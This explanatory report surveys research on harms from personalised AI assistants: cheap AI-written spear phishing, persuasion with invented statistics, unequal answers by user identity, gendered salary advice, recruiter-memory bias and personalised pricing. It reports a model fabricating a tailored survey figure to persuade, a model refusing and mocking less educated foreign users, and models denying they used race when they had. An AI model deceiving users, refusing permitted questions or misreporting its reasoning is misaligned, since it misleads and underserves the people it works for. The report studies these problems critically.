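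The two experiments may have had different results because their audiences differed. Nearly everyone in the smaller one was a student or researcher, so one offer could suit them all. It is harder to write one email that suits thousands of people across a whole university, so tailoring can help more there. The participants in the smaller experiment had also signed up to receive what they thought were targeted marketing emails. This probably made them less suspicious and could explain why so many clicked.

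AI-written emails can be useful to criminals even if they work less well than the best human ones, because they cost so little. Heiding and colleagues took an average of 34 minutes to research a target and write an email by hand. The AI emails cost about four cents each in their experiment and about three cents in the larger one. At these rates, tailoring emails to 100 people would take a person about 57 hours and get 24 clicks. AI emails to the same 100 people would get 10 clicks and cost a few dollars. Criminals could therefore afford to target people who wouldn't be worth half an hour of their time.

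Even when tailoring is easy, it still depends on the details being right. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers to judge emails that they knew were simulated phishing. The least personal emails mentioned only the participant's workplace. The second level added their name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a colleague and a shared project.

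With each extra level of personalisation, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, so moving from the first level to the fourth roughly doubled the odds. If 10% of people said they would click on the least personal email, about 19% would say the same of the most personal one. Participants said that accurate details about their jobs and routines made an email more believable, while wrong or vague details made them suspicious.

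Personal details could help an attacker even when they didn't get people to click. Among participants who said they wouldn't click, those who saw emails with more personal details were less likely to say they would report them and more likely to say they would delete them. If that happens in a real office, the security team may not hear about the attack in time to warn anyone else. But these were survey answers, and people may behave differently when they're busy at work.

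Criminals may not need to steal data to personalise phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used public Instagram posts from 200 people to generate about 18,000 emails, and found that as few as ten posts per person were enough. According to Help Net Security's *Public Instagram posts provide raw material for AI phishing campaigns*, people sometimes rated the AI's phishing emails as less suspicious than legitimate ones. This shows that the emails could look convincing, but not how many people would click on them. An assistant's memory could be more useful to a thief than Instagram, because people tell an assistant things they wouldn't post in public.

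### Invented statistics for a particular listener

A propagandist could also use a profile to decide which lies to tell. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) tested this with debates between people and GPT-4o mini. In some debates the model could invent statistics and sources, in some it had the participant's personality scores and details such as age and profession, and in some it had both this information and the freedom to invent evidence.

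One participant, a teacher, believed strongly in individual expression and opposed social media moderation. The version with both abilities inferred that she probably valued diverse perspectives and feared censorship. It responded to that fear by citing an invented survey in which 62% of users believed moderation led to healthier discussion.

The table shows how often people moved towards the model's side.

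| Type of debate | Moved towards the model's side |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 42.7% |
| With invented statistics | 43.5% |
| With personal details | 34.0% |
| With both | 51.0% |

The combination had the highest figure, but the study had only 33 participants. Each result has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Unlike the others, the version with both abilities had three copies of the model discuss each reply in private before one wrote it, so better planning could explain any real improvement.

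The low result for personal details alone could also be due to chance, but Timm and colleagues noticed a possible reason for it. The model used much of its reply to sympathise with the participant and restate their opinion, which left less room for arguments. When the model invented statistics without a profile of the participant, they could be irrelevant to that person's concerns. In one debate, it told someone who supported climate reporting rules how much the rules would cost companies, which was unlikely to worry that person.

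Lies are plausibly more persuasive when they fit the listener, but this experiment is too small to show it. The much larger political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that false claims were more persuasive than true ones, though they didn't test lies chosen for a particular person.

As with phishing, the low cost may matter more than the success rate. Even the most elaborate version of the debate cost less than half a cent, so $100 would pay for about 22,000 debates. A propagandist would still have to find that many people willing to argue with a chatbot. The participants in this study came from a survey platform and spent an average of an hour and three quarters on the study.

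## Do assistants give some groups worse or more stereotyped answers?

An assistant can treat its users unequally even if nobody is trying to deceive or exploit them. In experiments, some models answered less accurately when the user seemed foreign, poor or badly educated, and some recommended different universities and neighbourhoods depending on the user's race. Many of the differences are small, though, and which group is treated worse can depend on how researchers signal who the user is.

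### When is it wrong to treat users differently?

Someone who asks for halal recipes wants the assistant to leave out pork. But suppose a user called Mohammed asks for quick dinners and gets only halal ones. The assistant has guessed from his name that he is Muslim, and then assumed that he eats only halal food. Either guess could be wrong, and he never sees the recipes the assistant left out.

Many cases fall in between. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a high-school student who asks a chatbot which universities to consider. If nothing indicates the student's race, the chatbot suggests prestigious universities that historically admitted mostly white students. If the student adds that they are Black, it suggests historically Black colleges. It also takes race into account if the student only mentions volunteering for an organisation that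 mainly serves Black communities. The researchers argue that people who state their race in a request probably want the assistant to consider it, while people who reveal it in passing may not.

Accuracy is a simpler matter, because no group of users wants wrong answers about chemistry.

An assistant can discriminate directly or by proxy. If Amina's profile listed her ethnicity and the assistant sent her to an expensive lender because of it, that would be direct discrimination. In the loan example it had only her name, so it discriminated by proxy. A language model can do this by inferring her ethnicity from her name and acting on that, or by responding to the name itself without inferring ethnicity, for instance because similar names often appear near stories about debt in its training data. Deleting ethnicity from her profile would prevent direct discrimination but neither kind of discrimination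 by proxy.

### How the counterfactual test works

For two identity cues, such as a typical man's name and a typical woman's name, the counterfactual test measures:

*difference = average over requests of (quality of the answer with cue A − quality of the answer with cue B)*

If a model gets 90% of medical questions right with cue A and 87% with cue B, the difference is 3 percentage points. Models can answer the same question differently by chance, so researchers need many requests, or several answers to each.

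The test is hard to use when identity is relevant to the answer. A man and a woman who ask which cancer screenings they need should get different answers, so researchers would need a separate standard of quality for each. When a user asks which neighbourhood would suit them, people may not agree on what a good answer is.

Researchers often avoid this problem by choosing questions where identity shouldn't matter. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) had a doctor check that the right advice about each symptom was the same for everyone. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had nine people review their questions and dropped any that at least two reviewers thought might have different answers for different people. These checks make the results easier to interpret, but they exclude many of the requests for which people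 most want personalisation.

An average can also hide problems. If a model is too quick to send women to a doctor about headaches and too slow about chest pain, the two errors could cancel out. A model can also treat every group equally badly. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, point out that a chatbot that never responds has no bias towards any name.

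### Wrong answers and refusals

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They began each prompt with a short introduction in which the user described their life. In one experiment, they wrote pairs of introductions that differed in the user's education but kept the same hobbies and similar language. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

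| User | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 (8B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No introduction | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user but by only 4 for the less educated American. GPT-4's score barely changed, though it fell by 2 to 3 points with another set of less educated users. Llama 3 did much worse with any introduction, and worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Its errors look more like a small model's trouble following the question than bias against a group.

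Part of Claude's decline came from refusals. Across both sets of questions, it refused less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% with no introduction and 3.0% for less educated Americans. The other two models showed no such increase. When a user from a Russian village asked when ovulation usually occurs, Claude declined because the question wasn't related to fishing, folk music or his other interests. It answered the same question correctly for the other users. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users and in less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

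Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings could contribute to worse answers for some groups. People who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model may also learn to withhold answers that could confuse someone.

Some of Claude's replies suggest that it may instead have treated the introduction as a character to play, and answered as badly as it expected that character to. In one, it wrote that "my schoolin' mostly focused on more practical things", as if it were the user. The researchers admit that their invented users were caricatures, which would make this more likely. A real user who got such a reply would still have no answer, but few people introduce themselves this way. The models also date from 2024, so we can learn little about current assistants from the exact figures.

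### Does an assistant understand some users' feelings better?

Fang and colleagues tested 15 newer models with questions about emotions. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, not pride or relief. The researchers put a profile of the user in the system prompt, as a memory feature might. Kevin isn't the user, so the profile should make no difference.

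Each of the 30 profiles had an advantaged and a disadvantaged version. For example, one person was a full professor at Stanford in the advantaged version and a part-time lecturer at a regional university in the disadvantaged version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
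| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six of the 15 models did significantly better with advantaged profiles, by 1 to 5 points. Qwen2.5 did significantly better with disadvantaged profiles, and the other eight showed no clear difference. The six included most of the models that had scored highest without a profile, so more capable models aren't necessarily fairer.

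For Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.2, adding any user profile lowered scores more than changing the profile from advantaged to disadvantaged did. Llama 3.2 lost 20 points with an advantaged profile and less than 3 more with a disadvantaged one. The researchers also read the reasoning that some models write before answering, and found that most of these models had given the user's background too much weight.

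The researchers also asked three models for advice on the user's own problems, such as anxiety about a presentation, and compared the advice with experts' rankings. Claude 3.7 gave worse advice to women and non-binary people than to men, while a small Qwen model gave them better advice, so models don't all share a single pattern of bias.

### Do past conversations change the facts?

The users in those two experiments were invented. Kearney and colleagues instead used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They added a question to the end of each conversation and had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answer it. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits and politically charged facts, as well as pay. Since each question was worded identically for everyone, any difference between groups had to come from the earlier conversation.

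| Topic | Differences between groups |
| --- | --- |
| Medicine | Both models were more likely to advise most non-White groups to see a doctor, and less likely to advise older people to. |
| Benefits | Both were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified. |
| Law | Llama 3 was more likely to give women and non-binary people an answer in their favour. |
| Politics | Both gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary people and Hispanic people, and more conservative answers to Black people and older people. |

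The political questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more common, had factual answers. In some topics, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users' conversations, or between women's and men's.

With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. In the researchers' charts for gender and ethnicity, the consistent differences within a topic appear to be around 0.1 or less on a log-odds scale. A difference of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 52.5%. For medicine and law, the researchers had also chosen the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

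We also can't tell from the study which group got worse medical advice, because it measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. Advising more people to see a doctor could lead to better care or to needless worry.

It is also unclear what the models were responding to. Many participants were told to discuss their values or a controversial subject, so a model could have responded to their opinions as well as their writing style. Some may have stated their identity outright. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the differences between Black and White users could partly reflect where they lived.

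### Recommendations that follow race

Kantharuban and colleagues sent about 120,000 requests to seven models from 2024, asking them to recommend American universities or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Each simulated user stated their race, mentioned something that the models associated with a racial group, wrote in a dialect, or gave no sign of race. The researchers then used government statistics to calculate what share of each recommended university's students or neighbourhood's residents were of the user's race.

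The researchers then asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four models recommended to Black users.

| Model | No sign of race | Model denied using race | Model admitted using race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
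| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

When users had stated their race, the models mostly reported using it, and these recommendations changed the most. Even when the models reported not using race, the share of Black residents in the recommended areas was 3 to 7 percentage points higher than for users who gave no sign of their race. Users therefore can't rely on asking the model to find out whether race affected its answer.

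Indirect references, such as the student's volunteering, consistently shifted the recommendations. Dialect alone had little or no effect on which places the models chose, but it did affect how they described those places. Although all the users had the same transport needs, the models emphasised buses and the subway to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and access by car to Asian users. They also described neighbourhoods as "chef-friendly" to Hispanic users and "foodie-friendly" to Asian users, which seems to cast Hispanic people as cooks and Asian people as diners.

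Users who want an assistant to consider their race when it recommends neighbourhoods may still get a poor selection. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. The neighbourhoods Gemini recommended contained more than half.

Ignoring race wouldn't make the recommendations neutral either. White users got much the same suggestions whether or not they revealed their race, so the default answers already suited them. Users from other groups had to reveal more about themselves to get suggestions that suited them equally well.

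Guesses based on stereotyped hobbies or food have less effect on what users see. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that they changed the models' internal representations more than the answers. When a user had stated their gender and then discussed hobbies associated with another one, only Gemma 2 consistently reflected the stereotype in its answers. Between 8% and 26% more of its answers to requests, such as for advice or a story, mentioned the stereotyped gender, depending on the genders involved. Llama 3.1 did something similar with race. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, it wrote the user a story about "their" culture with Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never said where they came from.

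### Is one in a thousand a low rate?

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI found much less bias when they tested names. They took real first messages from ChatGPT users and had six models generate new replies as if each user had a different name stored in memory or custom instructions. GPT-4o then compared the replies in pairs, without being shown which name went with which reply, and judged whether they reflected a harmful stereotype.

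One user had asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A reply about education for Mary and one about engineering for John would count as a stereotype. But if the model picked between the two subjects at random, this would happen by chance in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse would happen equally often. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse rate:

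*net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it*

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% of pairs for every model. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality by gender or race. They also compared four of the models before and after the final stage of training, which had made gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times less common.

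Even a rate of 0.1% can affect many people. If an assistant had 100 million conversations and used the user's name in all of them, the name would lead to a stereotyped reply in 100,000. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, which would reduce the number to 15,000. Both figures are upper limits, because the measured rates were below 0.1%.

At the same rate, an individual would get at most one such reply in a thousand conversations. Nobody could detect that from their own chats, so finding it takes a study of this size.

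Rates also varied by task. Stereotypes were most common in responses to open-ended requests such as "write a story", where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%. All the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, with some exceptions, such as recommending Asian restaurants to people with Asian-sounding names.

The results for race are less reliable than those for gender. GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes agreed closely with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation was 0.67 for stereotypes about Black people and only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic people.

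The study's main limit is that it changed only users' names. Men and women, or Black and White users, may also differ in how they write and what they ask about, and an assistant could respond to those differences without using their names.

### Why dialect gives a different picture

Research on dialect suggests that this could matter. Much of it concerns African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In a well-known early study, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models tweets by a criminal defendant. According to Kearney and colleagues' summary, the models were more likely to give a harsher sentence if the tweets were in AAVE than if they were in standard American English. The defendant wasn't the model's user, so the study doesn't show that models give AAVE speakers worse answers, but it does show that a model can react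 to dialect when nobody has mentioned race.

Later tests with users have had mixed results. In the study by Kantharuban and colleagues, dialect barely affected which neighbourhoods the models recommended. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), two open models almost never refused sensitive requests written in dialects such as AAVE or Singapore English, so speakers of those dialects got more direct answers but less protection from harmful ones.

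### When cues for the same group disagree

Studies of bias usually pick one cue and treat it as a stand-in for the whole group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether this works. They reused and expanded the questions on medicine, law and pay from Kearney and colleagues, and signalled that users were Black or White, and male or female, in up to four ways:

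- **Name:** a note in memory gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone.
- **Stated identity:** the note said, for example, that the user was a Black man.
- **Past conversation:** the question followed a real conversation with someone from the group.
- **Dialect:** the question itself was in AAVE, as in "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." (This cue applied only to race.)

They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. For each cue, they recorded how the answer to each question differed from the answer to the same question without a cue. They then calculated the correlation between the changes produced by different cues, where 1 means a perfect match.

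Different lists of Black-associated names produced almost identical changes (0.99), and names matched stated identity fairly well (0.84). Dialect matched the other cues poorly, at 0.49 on average.

More surprisingly, the type of cue mattered more than the group. The changes in answers had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same type of cue, but only 0.66 between users from the same group with different types of cue. Adding a name changed the answers in mostly the same way whether the name was Tyrone or Scott.

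The remaining difference between groups was so small that the choice of cue could reverse it. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users while another showed an advantage for White users, by more than chance would explain. Cues conflicted in the same way over gender in eight of the nine. A researcher who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which group came off better 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, so these figures measure only disagreement.

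Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, using six cues and seven models. Their results were more consistent across cues overall, but the choice of cue could still change the findings about bias.

### Why the cues disagree

One reason is that some cues reveal much more than others. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to identify the race of the simulated Black users. The table shows how often the models answered "Black".

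| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated identity | 99% | 99% |
| Name, depending on the list | 5–11% | 9–36% |
| Dialect | 15% | 10% |
| Past conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

These figures may be too low, since models can infer a group without mentioning it. Still, a test that uses names may show little bias simply because the model often doesn't connect the name with a group.

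The other reason is that each cue also changes other features of the prompt. A past conversation makes it longer and introduces new topics, while dialect changes the grammar of the question. OLMo 2 never identified AAVE speakers as Black, yet its answers varied more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. Depending on the topic, its average result for AAVE was between 8% lower and 8% higher than for standard English. This looks like discrimination by proxy, where the model responds to the wording without inferring the speaker's group.

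Such differences matter even if the model is not responding to race itself. If Black users more often write in AAVE and the model gives AAVE speakers worse advice, Black users get worse advice on average. The cause matters for fixing the problem, because instructing a model to ignore race may do nothing if it is responding to grammar.

The disagreement between cues affects the earlier studies in different ways:

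| Study | Identity cue | What else could explain the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Invented introduction | Exaggerated style, role-play, having any introduction |
| Fang and colleagues | Detailed profile | Jobs, family and connections that differ along with status |
| Kearney and colleagues | Real past conversation | Topics, opinions and country |
| Kantharuban and colleagues | Statement, reference or dialect | Interests that the reference reveals |
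| Eloundou and colleagues | First name | A low rate could mean that names are a weak cue |

Comparisons with a user who has no profile are the weakest evidence of unequal treatment, because adding any information can change a model's answers. Claude's 26-point drop for the less educated Iranian user comes from such a comparison. It is fairer to compare that user with a more educated Iranian whose profile is equally detailed, and the gap is still more than 25 points. Similarly, the gap of up to 5 points between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles is better evidence of unequal treatment than the 20 points Llama 3.2 lost when given any profile.

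The low rates in OpenAI's study and the larger differences in other studies can both be correct, because a name changes little about a request, while dialect, past conversations and detailed profiles change a lot. Assistants with memory increasingly have all of these at once, and none of the studies measured their combined effect on real users.

Sending Amina's loan request again under her neighbour's name would therefore be only a partial test. If the assistant had responded to her wording or to something she asked last month, changing the name would make no difference and the assistant would appear fair. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people actually use and reporting each result separately, because an average could hide a large difference that appears with only one cue.

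## Can personalised AI skew jobs, pay and prices?

Unequal answers matter most when they affect what people earn or spend. A user who asks an assistant what salary to request can reject its advice. But a recruiter's assistant may judge a job applicant while holding a profile of the recruiter, not the applicant. The applicant can't correct that profile and may not know it exists.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. They show that models can recommend lower pay to women and can turn a recruiter's past choices into a preference for one sex, but not that anyone has earned less as a result. Real shoppers have seen different prices for the same groceries, though the company involved says it varied them at random.

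### Lower salary targets for women

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) simulated users asking what salary to request for a job in Denver. Each user stated a sex, an ethnicity or a migration status, such as refugee or expatriate. Four models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus) answered every version of the question 30 times, for junior and senior jobs in five fields.

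Of 400 comparisons between users who differed in one trait, 111 showed statistically significant differences, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The models often recommended substantially less to women than to men, and mostly recommended less to refugees. The gaps were more consistent when the researchers combined traits. A male Asian expatriate got higher recommendations than a female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 cases, though the researchers had chosen those traits because they had the highest and lowest average recommendations.

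The same four models showed almost no bias when they took a multiple-choice knowledge test in the role of each kind of person. Only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, so a developer who checked only for accuracy would have missed the problem with pay. Few people would mention their sex, ethnicity and migration status when asking about a salary, but as Sorokovikova and colleagues point out, an assistant with memory may already have stored all three.

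Newer models still advise women to ask for less money than men. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) first sent 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice, in which otherwise identical candidates said they were men or women. The men were advised to ask for $2,408 more on average. The researchers then sent 80,000 requests that signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended more to men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. The other two models were GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

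The models also advised women and men to negotiate for different things. In the open-ended advice, women received 80% of the mentions of childcare support, while men received 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options. When the models ranked 25 possible terms, they gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and stock options and relocation help higher priority for men. No candidate had mentioned children or a wish to work from home. The pattern closely matched 500 US adults' views on which terms suit a caregiver and which suit a breadwinner.

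A user would struggle to notice this, because each suggestion is reasonable on its own. A test that checks only for refusals would miss it too. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and a Llama model answered all 240 career questions in the study but worded the advice differently for different groups.

One defence of the models is that women may value flexible work more than men do on average, in which case the advice would suit many of them. Born and colleagues reply that such advice still judges a woman by her group when she has said nothing about her own wishes. They also cite research in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike once people saw how much long-term pay those terms would cost them.

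None of these experiments measured whether users follow the advice. If a woman followed it and her employer paid exactly what she asked for, even the smallest gap, $1,594, would cost her about $18,300 over ten years with annual raises of 3%.

### Why the gaps vary so much

The gaps were far smaller when models had to infer a user's identity from real conversations. The largest average difference Kearney and colleagues found was just over $400. The two models they tested recommended less to most non-White users and to older people, but Llama 3 recommended more to women than to men. A past conversation is a much weaker sign of identity than a name or a direct statement, which probably partly explains why the gaps were smaller.

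Some tailoring of pay advice is legitimate, because an assistant should help the side it is working for. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), GPT-4o's median recommendation differed by $23,000 depending on whether the new employee or the employer was asking. A user's gender doesn't change which side the assistant is working for, so this reason doesn't justify tailoring pay advice by gender.

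The direction of the bias can also reverse when a model assesses applicants instead of advising them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that seven of ten models tested were biased against men in at least one industry. But a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, summarised in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), found no reliable bias when applications for jobs, loans and medical care differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as the names did.

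### How a recruiter's past choices affect new applicants

Those hiring tests used models without memory. A recruiter's assistant might also remember whom the recruiter chose before, which could influence its recommendations at several steps:

1. The assistant summarises the recruiter's past choices. If they were mostly men, the summary may describe a preference for men that the recruiter never expressed.
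2. The recruiter asks for an accountant, and the assistant uses the summary to expand the request.
3. It writes a job description from the expanded request and searches for people whose biographies resemble it.
4. It re-ranks the results by how well they fit the description and the recruiter's history.
5. The recruiter picks someone near the top, and that choice goes into memory.

*From Personalization to Prejudice* (Gharat, Agrawal and Patro, 2025) simulated the first four steps with 1,000 invented recruiters, a set of biographies and versions of GPT-4.1. For each job, the recruiter's history showed one person shortlisted from a group of 4 to 10. The researchers set the chances of picking a man or a woman to match the share of each in that profession. Even so, 60.5% of the expanded requests mentioned a gender preference, because the assistant treated the profession's gender balance as the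 recruiter's own preference.

In the clearest test, the assistant only re-ranked a list of ten men and ten women. The researchers calculated what share of the recruiter's attention men would get, assuming people look more at the top of a list. By their formula, first place gets about 14% of the attention and twentieth place about 3%.

| Recruiter had previously chosen | Men's share before re-ranking | Men's share after |
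| --- | --- | --- |
| A man | 53% | 58% |
| A woman | 52% | 40% |

The gaps were larger when the assistant also personalised the search. Men then received 69% of the attention if the recruiter had chosen a man and 21% if the recruiter had chosen a woman. But memory explains only part of that difference, because recruiters who had chosen men were more often hiring in professions with many men.

When the researchers removed explicit signs of gender from the biographies and the memory, re-ranking barely changed men's share. Some clues to gender remained, such as the words "actress" and "waitress".

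Personalisation found candidates who were more like the people the recruiter had shortlisted before, which Gharat and colleagues count as a benefit. It is a benefit only if the earlier choices were good, because resembling biased choices more closely makes the new list worse.

The simulation didn't include the fifth step, in which biased choices feed back into memory. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a related build-up of bias over 100 exchanges, using six models and three memory systems. Simulated users asked ordinary questions but set some of them within prejudiced stories, for example blaming a setback at work on a particular group. After every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the assistant make decisions about other people, such as estimating their salary or creditworthiness, and changed only one of those people's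 traits at a time.

The assistants' bias grew over time and spread to areas unrelated to the original remarks. A user's prejudice could therefore harm people who have never used the assistant. But the researchers decided how often users made such remarks, so we don't know how quickly the bias would grow with real users, or whether it would grow at all with most of them.

### Two kinds of changing prices

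With dynamic pricing, the price depends on time or demand. A taxi may cost more after a concert, for example, but everyone who books the same trip at the same moment pays the same. With personalised pricing, the company could charge two people different fares for that trip, even if they book at the same moment, because of what it has learned about each of them. Nordqvist (2026), in *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions*, notes that people disagree about the exact definition. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, calls the practice surveillance pricing. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objects that using this term prejudges the practice.

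In January 2025 the FTC published early findings from documents it obtained from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that provide pricing tools or advice. These companies had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. Their tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and items left in an online basket.

The FTC gave only hypothetical examples, because it has to protect the companies' trade secrets. In one, a shop guesses that a customer is a new parent and shows them expensive baby thermometers first. This changes which products the customer sees, but not their prices. The findings show that companies sell the means to personalise prices, but not how many people have paid more as a result. The FTC (2026) is still collecting evidence, and in October it ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information.

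The best-documented case of different prices for different people involves Instacart, a US grocery delivery company. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 shoppers in four cities added the same items from the same shop to their baskets at the same time. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. Instacart said it was testing prices at random and denied using customers' characteristics to set them, according to Mashable's *Instacart is immediately ending controversial price tests*.

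If that is right, the prices differed between shoppers but were not personalised. Instacart ended the tests that December. PBS News' *Instacart ends program where users see different prices for the same item* (2025) reports that the tests were meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. A company that combined results like these with customer profiles would have much of what it needs to personalise prices.

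### What a shopping assistant gives away

An assistant that shops for its user could accidentally reveal how much the user would pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had one model buy headphones from another. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer had a description of its user, for example as a consultant who flies often and wants a reliable premium product. In the other half, it had a budget in dollars and strict instructions to keep it secret. A third model then read each conversation and estimated the most that the user would pay.

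The buyer revealed more about its user's means when it had a description of the user than when it had a secret budget. For every extra dollar the user was supposed to be willing to pay, the estimate rose by a dollar with a description but by only 21 cents with a budget. With a description, it still rose by 93 cents after the user's job, lifestyle and possessions were deleted from the conversation, because the buyer had also revealed the user's means through how it shopped, for instance by hesitating over a $40 difference. Telling an assistant not to mention money therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

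The researchers decided in advance what each kind of person would pay, so the experiment shows that models can recognise each other's assumptions about consultants and students. Real consultants may be willing to pay less than the researchers assumed. The seller also didn't use the estimates to set a price.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) examines bargaining. The most successful sellers started far above cost and lowered their prices gradually, so buyers paid different prices depending on how hard they resisted. Buyers that gave in quickly immediately revealed what they were willing to pay. An assistant that is agreeable by default could therefore cost its user money.

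### A higher fee without any record of disability

Suppose a grocery delivery service has 200 customers, and each delivery costs it £2. Customers who can easily get to a shop will pay up to £4 for delivery, and those who can't will pay up to £8. The company uses past orders to predict which group each customer is in, and charges each of them the most they will pay.

It has no information about disability, but 70 of its 100 disabled customers have trouble getting to a shop, compared with 20 of its 100 other customers.

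| Customers | Pay £4 | Pay £8 | Average fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disabled | 30 | 70 | £6.80 |
| Not disabled | 80 | 20 | £4.80 |

Disabled customers pay £2 more on average because the company's system has learned who keeps ordering when the fee rises. This is discrimination by proxy, even though the company could truthfully say that it never considered disability. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a draft FTC policy includes a similar example of a food delivery company that charges people more because their data shows they are less likely to leave home.

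### When personalised prices help poorer buyers

Economists point out that a single price can be worse. If the delivery company had to charge everyone the same fee, it would make a profit of £400 from 200 orders at £4, or £540 from 90 orders at £8. It would choose £8, and the other 110 customers would go without. With personalised fees, those 110 can order for £4 and nobody pays more than £8.

The benefit depends on how many customers have no alternative. If only 60 had trouble getting to a shop, an £8 fee would earn £360, and the company would earn more by charging everyone £4. Switching to personalised fees would then double the fee for those 60 customers without lowering it for anyone else.

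Willingness to pay also has to rise with income. It often does for a holiday, but a disabled customer on a low income may pay £8 because they have no other way to get food. The predictions have to be accurate as well, since the system will charge a poorer customer the higher price if it mistakes them for a richer one.

Finally, there has to be competition. Even the customers who pay £4 gain almost nothing in this example, because £4 is the most the delivery is worth to them. Prospyr quotes a warning in the FTC's draft that a monopolist could use personalised prices to take all the benefit that buyers would otherwise get. A rival that charged everyone £3 would make it impossible to charge anyone £8, as long as customers knew about the rival and could easily switch.

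Evidence from real markets doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Alavi and Nozari cite a 2023 study by Dubé and Misra, which found that personalised pricing based on machine learning raised sellers' profits substantially but had mixed effects on consumers.

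## Which safeguards reduce these risks, and at what cost?

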